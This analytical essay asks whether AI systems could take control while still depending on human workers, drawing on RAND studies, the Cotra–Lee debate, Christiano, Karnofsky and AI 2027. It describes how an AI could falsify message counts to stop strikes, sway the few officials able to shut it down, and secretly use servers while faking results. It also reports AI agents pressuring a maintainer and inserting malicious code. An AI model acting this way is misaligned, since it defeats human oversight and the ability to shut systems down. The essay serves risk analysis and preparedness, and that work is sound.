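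Control of communications may matter most, because the driver's decision depends on how many others she expects to join. A system that runs the staff messaging app could show her a false count of volunteers, or delay a call to stop work until after the shift had begun. It could also put friends on different shifts. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how fragile collective action can be, using an imagined group of 100 people. The first will act alone, the second will act once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have acted. But if the second person waits for two others, only the first acts. An AI that knew how many others each worker was waiting for could prevent a walkout by giving one person a pay rise.

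No employer knows its staff that well, and people's willingness changes from day to day. Drivers and pickers also meet at the loading dock, where software can't alter what they tell each other. Brazil's drivers organised largely through WhatsApp groups, which was fast but relied on an app they didn't control. In a show of hands at a meeting, everyone sees the result and knows that the others have seen it too. The driver lacks this shared knowledge when she decides alone.

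The example is most useful for cases of slow or disputed harm, because a driver who believed the systems were poisoning people would not be considering a £1,000 bonus.

### Who could switch the systems off

Switching a system off takes far fewer people than a strike. A company can stop serving a model to all its customers in minutes, and a technician can cut the power to a room of servers. But the few people who can do this control only some of the systems. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, a customer can end only its own use, and a government can order shutdowns only within its borders. If anyone can download a model, or if it has copied itself onto other machines, nobody has a complete list of where it is running. Somani and colleagues note that people can run and modify open-source models without anyone monitoring them.

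Vermeer, the RAND scientist, has examined three technical last resorts against a rogue AI spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics below, and building specialised AI to fight the rogue one. According to 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, which relays an article in Vox, he thinks we are not prepared for such a system. The first two options would also disable much of what people need to recover. Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access for five days in January 2011, and the OECD put the direct cost at $90 million or more. No official has the authority to shut down the internet worldwide.

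Even when someone has the authority to shut AI systems down, doing so costs more as a country comes to depend on them, as the CrowdStrike outage suggested on a small scale. Suppose that shutting down the systems that run a country's payments and logistics would cost £10 billion in lost output, and that leaving them on would cause £500 billion of damage if they were hostile. A shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance that they are hostile is above 2%. If greater dependence raises the cost of a shutdown to £200 billion, the chance has to be above 40%. The potential damage would probably grow too, which should make a minister quicker to act. But the public would see the £200 billion loss at once, and might never know what the shutdown had prevented. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days when users protested, even though no economy depended on that model.

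Governments have begun to address loss of control over AI in legislation and policy documents. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists a California law, a US Senate bill and an EU code of practice that refer to it. China's AI safety framework does too, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). That paper proposes building on the emergency system that China has used since the early 2000s.

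Practical preparation lags behind. In July 2025 Somani and colleagues found no common framework among governments for analysing such emergencies, no agreement among researchers and officials on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels. At level 4, incidents are widespread, there is evidence that AI systems are hiding what they do, and someone has suffered measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Officials could be sure of level 5 only after trying those measures and seeing them fail, so they would need to act well before then.

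Some of the gaps look fixable. RAND has run exercises in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council during an AI crisis. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that existing bodies could extend their crisis procedures without a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, could plan for market shocks caused by AI.

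*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) found that research still dealt almost entirely with preventing a loss of control rather than responding to one. The paper separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the first kind, people can contain the system and then neutralise it. For the second, the paper recommends investing immediately in resilience, to limit what an AI could attack. As long as AI systems depend on people to maintain their hardware and power supply, most incidents should be of the first kind, because somebody could in principle cut the power.

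### How much protection the veto gives

Sceptics have a strong argument that a harmful system would have to prevent every attempt by workers to stop it for as long as it needed them, since workers who failed once could try again. A few workers might be enough. A city's cold stores, for example, might depend on a handful of refrigeration engineers whose job no newcomer could learn in a week. A developer, a data-centre operator, a power company or a government might also each be able to shut down a particular system alone. If a system were openly killing people, all of them would have a reason to act at once, and the system would have no soldiers of its own to stop them.

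However, an AI system may not need its own soldiers. Martin argues that if factory workers left to set up production on someone else's land, the landowner would call the police and their old company would easily hire replacements. If strikers occupied an AI-run warehouse, its human owners could also call the police, who would be enforcing ordinary property law. Shareholders, satisfied customers and workers with good bonuses would also have honest reasons to keep the systems running. In a gradual loss of control, people trying to shut the systems down would face opposition from these groups long before they faced the AI itself.

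Also, only a few people can order a shutdown, which makes them easier to influence than a workforce. In the July 2026 test, Mythos 5 argued with one student and pressed one maintainer. A system trying to stay running could focus in the same way on the dozen or so officials and executives who might stop it. It might persuade them with accurate figures on what a shutdown would cost, without deceiving or blackmailing them.

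The second half of premise 2 is therefore most convincing when the harm is obvious and continuing and the workers the system needs are hard to replace. These conditions would probably hold if an AI system tried to kill people on a large scale by means that needed months of human labour. They would not hold if the system had done its harm before anyone understood it. They would also not hold if people lost control of the system for good but were still paid and could still buy what they needed, because most workers would have no reason to stop.

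## How many people AI systems need in order to keep running

The sceptic's third premise is that AI systems cannot defeat or discard people because they need people to keep running. Striking lorry drivers, for example, have leverage over an AI system only while it needs lorry drivers. Nobody seriously disputes that AI systems need people at present. If everyone died tonight, most data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks, and no robot could repair the grid. People disagree about how many workers the systems need, how soon that number could fall, and whether needing people would stop a system from ruling them.

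### What the systems would have to do for themselves

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone, partly because people no longer agreed on what "artificial general intelligence" meant. Her more concrete test is whether, if every human suddenly died, AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely with the chips, factories and robots that existed that day.

To survive, the AI systems would have to maintain their existing infrastructure. Robots would look after the power stations, power lines and data centres, and replace worn parts, which other robots would have to make. At first, the systems could grow by distilling themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. To grow further, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build new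 data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, Cotra adds, they would need substitutes for whatever ran short, and protection from geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the Sun and can damage power grids.

These jobs have very different deadlines. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI, lasts five to seven years. A system that could keep the electricity on would therefore have several years to learn to make chips, while its population shrank gradually. If chips failed at random, with an average life of six years, a tenth of them would still work after about fourteen years. This estimate is probably too high, because older chips are likely to fail faster. Still, it suggests that power and repairs are more urgent than chipmaking, even though chip factories get more attention.

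AI systems would need more than skill to pass Cotra's test. If they knew how to run a power plant but people still did the work, they might not be able to build enough robots in time after the people died. Cotra doubts that this gap between having the skill and doing the work would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate themselves and face little consumer regulation. That is a fair description of chip design, but regulators oversee most of what electricity companies do, and the equipment stays in service for decades. Cotra answers that AI companies could buy or build the slower parts of the supply chain themselves.

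In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures progress by whether a sector has reached "adequacy", the point at which machines could produce something, however slowly, with no people at all. No major sector has reached it. Farmers would lose most of their yield without tractors and combine harvesters, but if the farmers disappeared, the harvest would still fall by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000. A sector can therefore be 99% mechanised and still produce nothing without people. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and that the production of AI hardware will reach it later. She also warns that adequacy will be hard to spot, since no company would hand its work to machines that could only just manage it.

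### Two forecasts

In 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated in the magazine *Asterisk* when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years, and she had written in her January post that it might happen within five. Lee put the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen, though he said it was hard to put numbers on any of this.

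Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where the robotics company Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance costs and thin margins held them back. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but they will take years to displace most drivers. Once the first humanoid prototype can match a person, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

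Both of Lee's examples are services that have to share the street with the public and charge low prices. A chip factory is a closed building full of very expensive machines, and Cotra expects AI companies to want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can make, and to pay heavily for them. Automation could therefore spread faster in chip factories than it did in those services. But the factories depend on mines, roads and power lines, and much of that work is as scattered and poorly paid as food delivery.

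Cotra and Lee also disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet useful. Cotra suspects the problem is their software, while Lee thinks their hardware also falls well short. If Cotra is right, one software improvement could quickly make every existing robot more useful, but if Lee is right, manufacturers will have to design and build better robots, which takes years.

### Hands and breakdowns

The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force a job needs. Lee said in his debate with Cotra that robots can dance because dancing is mostly physics, but that picking something up without crushing it is much harder. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to teach a robot the same skill. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned a common reply, that robots may not need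 to copy the hand. Driverless cars, for example, don't see as people do, but they make up for it with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

Lee himself weakened this objection by suggesting that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He seems right, which makes durability the more serious problem. He imagined a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals small cuts by itself.

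A company can tolerate frequent robot breakdowns if it has people to do the repairs, but a self-sufficient fleet would have to repair itself. If a robot works for *T* hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes *R* hours of other robots' labour, including making the parts, then the fleet has a fraction 1 − *R*/*T* of its working time left for anything else. The numbers below are only illustrations.

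| Working hours between breakdowns | Time left for other work if a repair takes 50 hours | If a repair takes 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | None |
| 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 99% |

A robot that failed once a week might easily belong in the top row. In the worst case in that row, the whole fleet spends all its time repairing itself, and building more robots doesn't help because each one needs repairs too. Once robots run for about a thousand hours between failures, further gains in reliability matter much less. Lee may therefore be right that today's robots fall far short, but robots wouldn't need to last as long as a human body.

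### The last 1% of each job

Lee argued that companies have no reason to buy a humanoid robot for most tasks, because a simpler machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply and a person can carry the parts to it. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs, hire people to do the rest, and then use both to expand production. Each worker would produce far more, but companies would still need some workers. Lee recalled that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

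Cotra expects AI to become able to do the remaining physical tasks all at once. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with different methods, but AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because developers had trained models on a very broad range of text. She thinks broad training will do something similar for physical work. The comparison is imperfect because the text already existed in enormous quantities, while nobody has a comparable record of how it feels to do physical tasks such as freeing a seized valve. Companies are now trying to create that record. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to firms that wanted them to generate training data.

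Collier also asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where automation may not be profitable. A firm has much less reason to automate a small factory that makes one kind of seal than a step that holds up chip production, even though a chip plant may be unable to run without that seal. Cotra again answered that general-purpose robots could take over such work without a separate project for each factory. Her forecast on this point depends on robots that don't exist yet.

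### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asked his audience to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge is tacit. AI Impacts makes the same argument, noting that engineers pass this expertise on through apprenticeship and that rival organisations have struggled to copy it. If restarting the factories did take decades, existing GPUs, which last five to seven years, would wear out long before new ones could be made.

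Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge while the experts are still there, because replacing scarce experts is profitable. She added that a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but wasn't sure that automation would produce them. He supposed that manufacturers had already automated most routine tasks, leaving people to do the unpredictable ones, such as mending a machine in the middle of the night.

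The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues offers the sceptic some support, since AI advice did little for beginners. However, it tested advice to people, not machines that learn by doing. Cotra's first reply is the more persuasive, because it depends only on companies continuing to record and automate what their staff do, not on a leap in intelligence.

AI Impacts makes another argument that supports the sceptic. A system that planned to do without people would want to be sure it could run the whole supply chain, and it could find out only by trying. People would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than they would detect an AI lying about its aims. But this argument assumes that the attempt would look suspicious. If the owners had asked the system to run the factory and were pleased with the results, it would learn that it could run one and would have no need to hide the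 attempt.

Robots may not be the only way for AI systems to keep running without people. Cotra thinks very intelligent systems might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would make mines and chip factories unnecessary. Lee didn't rule this out, but he compared it to building a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near making something that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Neither of them had evidence about how long such work would take, and their disagreement about it probably explains much of the gap between ten years and fifty.

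### The robots that companies have bought

Current sales figures support Lee's description of the present. Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 new ones, 59% of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most of the new robots do a narrow range of work. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% handle materials or load and unload other machines, and another 16% weld or solder. These are mostly arms fixed in one place, so they could not travel to a substation.

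Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Nearly half of them move goods, according to the federation's figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Its count included only about 7,000 full-size humanoids, though the true total is higher because the count leaves out consumer and military ones. The federation said that most current uses of humanoids were specialised and often required a person to operate the robot remotely. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were testing them one or two at a time, or sometimes by the dozen.

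Kommersant's *IFR* (2026) describes two cases that favour Cotra's view. The Chinese battery maker CATL put a robot on a production line to fit connectors, replacing manual work on that step with an accuracy above 99%. The American company Figure AI said that several of its robots had sorted parcels for about 200 hours without help from operators. Both jobs consist of one repeated movement in a tidy place, and Figure was reporting on its own product. But 200 hours is much longer than the hour or two that Lee imagined for a prototype.

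Cotra asked Lee whether, if production of good humanoids doubled every year, he would extrapolate the trend as forecasters do for solar panels. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, nearly doubling shipments each year. If shipments then doubled every year, the total would reach about 77 million by the end of 2035. If sales instead doubled every year from the 7,000 sold in 2025, the total would be about 14 million. So tens of millions of humanoids within Cotra's ten years is possible in theory.

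Industrial robots are a less encouraging precedent. They too are useful and get cheaper, yet their number has taken about seven years to double, and the federation expects annual installations to reach only 806,000 by 2029. Lee accepted that manufacturers can cut costs predictably once production takes off, but he doubted whether the machines would last long enough to be worth buying, and a bank's sales forecast can't settle that. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. If most of the progress went into specialised machines, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential.

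Some people want AI systems to keep depending on human maintenance. One reader of Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, suggested banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers. Another thought it would be enough to require an on-site operator for every ten repair robots. The first reader objected that an inspector can see how dexterous a robot is but can't easily tell whether someone has connected it to the internet. RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) also recommends favouring specialised robot designs over general ones, mainly to limit what a hijacked robot could do. According to the report, few if any such limits come without an economic cost.

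### How many people, and which ones

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, and Lee didn't object to the figure. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain and work out how many people could die tomorrow without affecting the systems.

AI systems could need a few million people or most of the working population to keep running, depending on which supporting workers are counted. Deloitte, a consultancy, estimated a few years ago that the chip industry employed more than two million people. The International Energy Agency counted about 67 million energy workers in 2022, and data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Counting the same share of energy workers adds only about one million people. That is too low, because a grid can't run with 1.5% of its workers, and because those workers also depend on farmers, doctors and road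 crews.

Before AI systems became self-sufficient, the number of people they need would first fall when an AI could direct people without special skills through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggested that a thousand such people might sustain an AI population, while Lee thought it would take tens of millions.

Part of this gap came from a misunderstanding. Cotra assumed that millions of robots would do nearly all the physical work and people would do the small remainder, as in almost fully automated factories today. After she explained this, Lee still disagreed. He said somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck, and somebody else has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to connect the fibre. He also argued that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI wouldn't need people at all, because it could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep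 replacing them.

An example with invented numbers illustrates Lee's point about distance. Suppose that keeping AI systems running takes the work of 10 million people, and that robots learn to do 99.9% of it. The remaining work would fill 10,000 jobs. But if it arises without warning at 200,000 sites, and each site needs someone present day and night, it would take about a million people, since covering one post round the clock takes roughly five. Most of them would spend their time waiting. If the sites could wait a day for a travelling worker who covered fifty of them, 20,000 people would be enough. The number therefore depends on how much delay the systems can tolerate as well as on how good the robots are. An AI population with spare capacity could tolerate long delays.

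The skill of the workers an AI system needs matters as much as their number. Refrigeration engineers might shut down a city's cold stores by refusing to work, but they have this leverage only while they are hard to replace. If the system could guide a newcomer through the job well enough over an earpiece, it could replace an engineer who refused with almost anyone who agreed. That would weaken the workers' position long before robots could do the work.

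A small workforce would be easier to control than a large one. A system that needs tens of millions of people has to keep something like a country running, with food, schools and wages, and it can't watch or bribe everyone. Paying a thousand people £1 million each would cost £1 billion a year, which a system in charge of several large companies could afford. But each member of a small crew could do far more damage by walking out, so the system would have good reason to treat them very well or watch them very closely.

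### What extinction would take

As Cotra points out, AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, asks instead what it would take to kill everyone.

Vermeer described the method in Scientific American. The three researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate.

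One group of researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter.

The RAND researchers could not rule out extinction through a pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's finding that gases with an extreme warming effect present "a true extinction threat", though the researchers added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The mass of gas needed is slightly less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, and inspectors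 would have to miss all of it.

RAND concluded that an AI would fail unless it met all four requirements in the study, including control of key physical systems and the ability to carry on without human maintainers. If people delegated only digital work to AI, they might still provide the physical help it needed at first. According to The Sociable, the study accepted human help as an alternative to capable robots in the pandemic scenario. But that help would run out as people died, and the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", probably before the AI had reached the last survivors. This is the best evidence for premise 3, and it applies to any plan that kills people faster than machines can replace them.

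The study also left a gap in that argument. It noted that a collapsed society would be less able to withstand the next natural disaster, so humanity might die out later even if the AI had stopped working. An attacker could also combine methods. An AI might therefore not have to kill everyone itself, though it would then be relying on chance.

### An AI that did not mind dying

An AI system's dependence on people to keep it running would restrain it only if it wanted to survive. A system that did not care about surviving could kill the people it depends on and fail with them, which AI Impacts describes as a form of murder-suicide, an act some humans commit. Such a system would not need to make chips or open mines. It would only have to keep running until it had done everything its plan required. In RAND's pandemic scenario, that could still mean running for a long time without maintainers,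 because the system would have to kill isolated survivors. A system that used warming gases would have less need to keep running afterwards, because the gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. But it would first have to manufacture them on a scale that would require either a great many workers or factories it controlled.

AI Impacts doubts that many systems would be like this. The long-term goals that might turn a system against people, according to the instrumental convergence argument, would also give it a reason to preserve itself. A system without long-term goals has less reason to do either.

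That reasoning covers the systems proponents usually worry about, but not two others. Someone like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo might deliberately give an AI a destructive goal. And a system that did want to survive might misjudge what it could manage. AI Impacts thinks a careful system would not risk its future on untested skills, but the agent that tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's project in July 2026 acted on a mistaken inference about how to reach its target. A system could be just as mistaken about its ability to run a power grid, in which case its need for people would not protect them.

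### Whether control requires killing

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. It gave the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. It argued that an AI that won control this way could then take as long as it needed to cause extinction, for example by making one part of the population kill another. The Observatory also objected that RAND had examined three routes without explaining why a more advanced AI would keep to them. That is a reasonable objection to any study of this kind, but one reader pointed out that the Observatory had not described a fourth route.

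The comparison with Rotterdam is weaker than it seems because Germany also had an army in the Netherlands. German troops had invaded four days before the bombing and had already reached the city. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign. The Dutch surrendered because that army was there to occupy them and because Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. In the Blitz, German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians, about 0.09% of the population and roughly seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam. Britain did not surrender, and Germany could not land troops to force it to. An AI system without physical control would also have no army to occupy a country, and in most cases it would have no aircraft to bomb one.

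But the Observatory's broader point, that controlling people is different from killing them, doesn't depend on the Rotterdam example. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. Premise 3 is therefore right that a system can't get rid of the people it depends on, at least if it wants to survive and understands what it needs, but it can still rule them.

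The rest of the Dutch experience supports this. The occupiers relied on Dutch officials, police and railway staff, most of whom stayed at their posts, and with their help deported and murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. The occupiers' dependence on these workers did not protect the victims, whose own labour the occupiers did not need. In September 1944, with Allied armies approaching, the railway workers went on strike at the request of the government in exile. Germany brought in its own railwaymen to run the trains it needed and for several weeks blocked food shipments to the western cities, where around 20,000 people died of hunger that winter. An AI system without robots would have had to find other people willing to run the trains. But if AI systems had taken control everywhere, no outside army would have been coming to help the strikers.

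## Whether digital control could come first and physical control later

An AI system that ruled people while depending on their labour would have a strong reason to acquire robots, because robots would make strikes ineffective. The sceptic's fourth premise is that AI systems cannot move from digital to physical control while people object, because people would have to mine the metal, build the factory and fit the motors, and they could all stop work.

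### The sequence argument

The proponent's reply depends on the order of events. Robots might be necessary to complete a takeover without being necessary for people to lose control, because whoever directs money, plans and institutions can have people build the robots. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems come to direct much of a society's money, planning and institutions while people do the physical work.
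2. People lose the practical ability to overrule those systems before robots can replace human workers.
3. The systems use their position to have people build robots, by placing orders and paying wages.
4. Nobody stops the building before the robots can do without the people.

The claim that delegating only digital work to AI systems is enough for a loss of control depends on step 2. Steps 3 and 4 only explain how the systems could later keep running without people.

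The argument also has a version without step 2. People who could still overrule the systems might buy robots and connect them anyway, because they trust the systems and want the work done. Premise 4 would then be true but give no protection, since nobody objected. This version shows that digital-only delegation may not last, but not that it is enough to cause a catastrophe, because people would have delegated physical work too before anything went wrong.

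### Four accounts of the order of events

Four well-known scenarios describe how AI systems might go from computer work to controlling the physical economy, but they are not evidence that this would happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, and his co-writers produced *AI 2027* (2025) by repeatedly asking what would happen next. A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. But writing out the steps shows where a story depends on robots.

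The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to replace the picture of a single malicious AI system that surprises its makers. It describes a slow failure and a sudden one. In the slow failure, AI gets much better at goals people can quickly measure than at the goals they care about. Automated law enforcement reduces complaints by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. Investors own shares in very profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. People correct these problems for a while, until doing so becomes too hard for human reasoning. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. None of this requires robots, because people could still do the policing and construction while losing the ability to tell whether the work benefits them.

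In the sudden version, training produces some systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They behave usefully until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. Robots matter more in this version, because systems that outlast an economic collapse need people or robots to maintain them. Christiano adds a bloodless variant in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. If the forces were human, the AI systems would have to alter the order before it reached the soldiers or persuade them to disobey it.

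One reader complained that *What failure looks like* gives the impression that robot armies never seize control. In an early form of the sequence argument, Christiano replied that robot armies were an important part of the sudden version, and that he expected a robot takeover perhaps a year or so after people lost the ability to steer events. He had written about the earlier period because people could still have prevented the takeover then.

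In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described the route to catastrophe he considered most likely. The order is different there, because AI systems already design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, and operate robots, before anything goes wrong. He thought that removing almost any single element of the story would still leave some risk. But he also thought that people would probably be fine if every system trained at the time with deep learning, the method behind current AI, turned against them at once. His talk therefore supports the version in which people themselves connect AI to the robots.

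Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean something more violent, in which AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He imagines that the first AI system able to do a remote worker's job arrives around 2036 and takes 10³⁰ calculations to train. If running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the computers that trained the system could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or roughly 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, they could run about 30 million.

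Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. He therefore thinks the AI systems would need a "headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies might buy or rent it in their own names. Or the systems might secretly use a company's servers and fake the results, so that the owners think the servers are doing company work. Allies, or people unaware of the plan, would then manufacture robots that the AI systems could secretly access. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, other countries would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small states.

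The headquarters seems to be the weakest part of this account. Karnofsky suggests a huge AI population could fit into a small space, perhaps underground. However, its electricity supply would be hard to hide. A leading AI chip of 2023 does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and draws roughly a kilowatt, including its cooling. With ten copies to a chip, 300 million copies would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, about Britain's average electricity use. Better chips might cut this to a tenth by 2036, which is still about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Spreading the systems over many sites, or hiding them in data centres that people already run, would avoid this problem, but people could still switch them off.

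In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI system is working against it. A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the system, which then designs a successor loyal to the system rather than to the company. By December 2027 the successor is advising senior members of the American government. It could perhaps launch a coup, but people could still shut it down, so it works through ordinary politics and makes itself hard to give up. The story describes that month as probably the last in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future, although they still do the physical work.

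In the AI 2027 scenario, people lose control of the AI system before it has enough robots to replace their labour. The American government uses the system to industrialise rapidly, and the system releases a biological weapon only when it has enough robots. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2030 as the earliest date for a move against people, so there could be about two years in which people have lost control but the system would still fail if they stopped work. They keep working because the economy is booming and most of them see nothing wrong.

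In an interview recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo described to Luisa Rodriguez how a robot economy could be built. He said an AI company would at first pay millions of people to work in special economic zones, with AI systems coaching unskilled recruits through their phones. It would buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots. He expected AI systems to learn to operate the robots very quickly, and thought producing enough robots would take longer. He argued that a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, because grass does. The growth rate of grass is a biological upper limit, and it is weak evidence of how fast people could make motors and bearings.

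Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to do office work before physical work. Their Forethought paper *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, describes how physical industry might grow in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and eventually very small machines build almost anything.

They estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before any worker is replaceable. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. The first two gains probably overlap, because the best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers. The laboratory trial with beginners also suggests that advice can help much less with some kinds of work.

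For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year, whereas the latest doubling took six years. American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, so if they made only more buildings and machines, they would double their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might halve that time. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also uses data on American industry and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest this method.

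| Account | Who does the physical work as AI systems gain influence | Where robots become necessary |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, slow version | People could do all of it | Nowhere |
| *What failure looks like*, sudden version | People and automated systems | After the collapse, to maintain the systems that survive |
| Karnofsky | People, including allies and unwitting workers, and perhaps robots | Before open conflict |
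| *AI 2027* | People at first, then robots that they built | Before the AI system kills everyone |
| Forethought | People whom AI directs | When better direction can't raise output any further |

Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought account is about industrial growth, and they do not claim that people lose control in the first stage. They do say that many routes to a takeover involve new physical infrastructure, so faster growth could bring a takeover sooner.

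### Slow experiments and rival AI systems

Lee's main reply to accounts like these is that intelligence can't replace experiments. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he reviews a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who guess that a superintelligent AI might need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and then design living factories. Lee notes that the book also calls AI models too complex to predict, because developers grow them through training instead of designing them part by part. He agrees, and thinks living things, battles and elections are just as unpredictable, so even a very clever planner would have to test its ideas in the real world, where tests are slow and often fail.

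For example, finding out whether a new robot design can run for 1,000 hours without breaking down takes about six weeks of continuous testing, and 10,000 hours takes about fourteen months. Testing many robots at once gives a better average but does not make a bearing wear out sooner. Engineers can speed up some tests with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they then have to check that the parts fail in the same way. This objection is a serious problem for the timetable in *AI 2027*, and a bigger one for the tiny machines in Forethought's third stage. It matters much less for the first stage, in which people use machines that already exist.

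Lee also thinks chess misleads people about conflict. Both players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start with almost nothing. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, helped win a war, but Roosevelt and Truman kept the power. In the gradual case, however, AI systems start with some resources, because companies and governments have already given them budgets to manage.

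The Manhattan Project also supports step 3. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build a bomb. The government had soldiers, secrecy laws and a popular war, and Soviet spies still learned about the project. Even so, the project shows that people will build something enormous without asking what it is for if they trust the institution that pays them.

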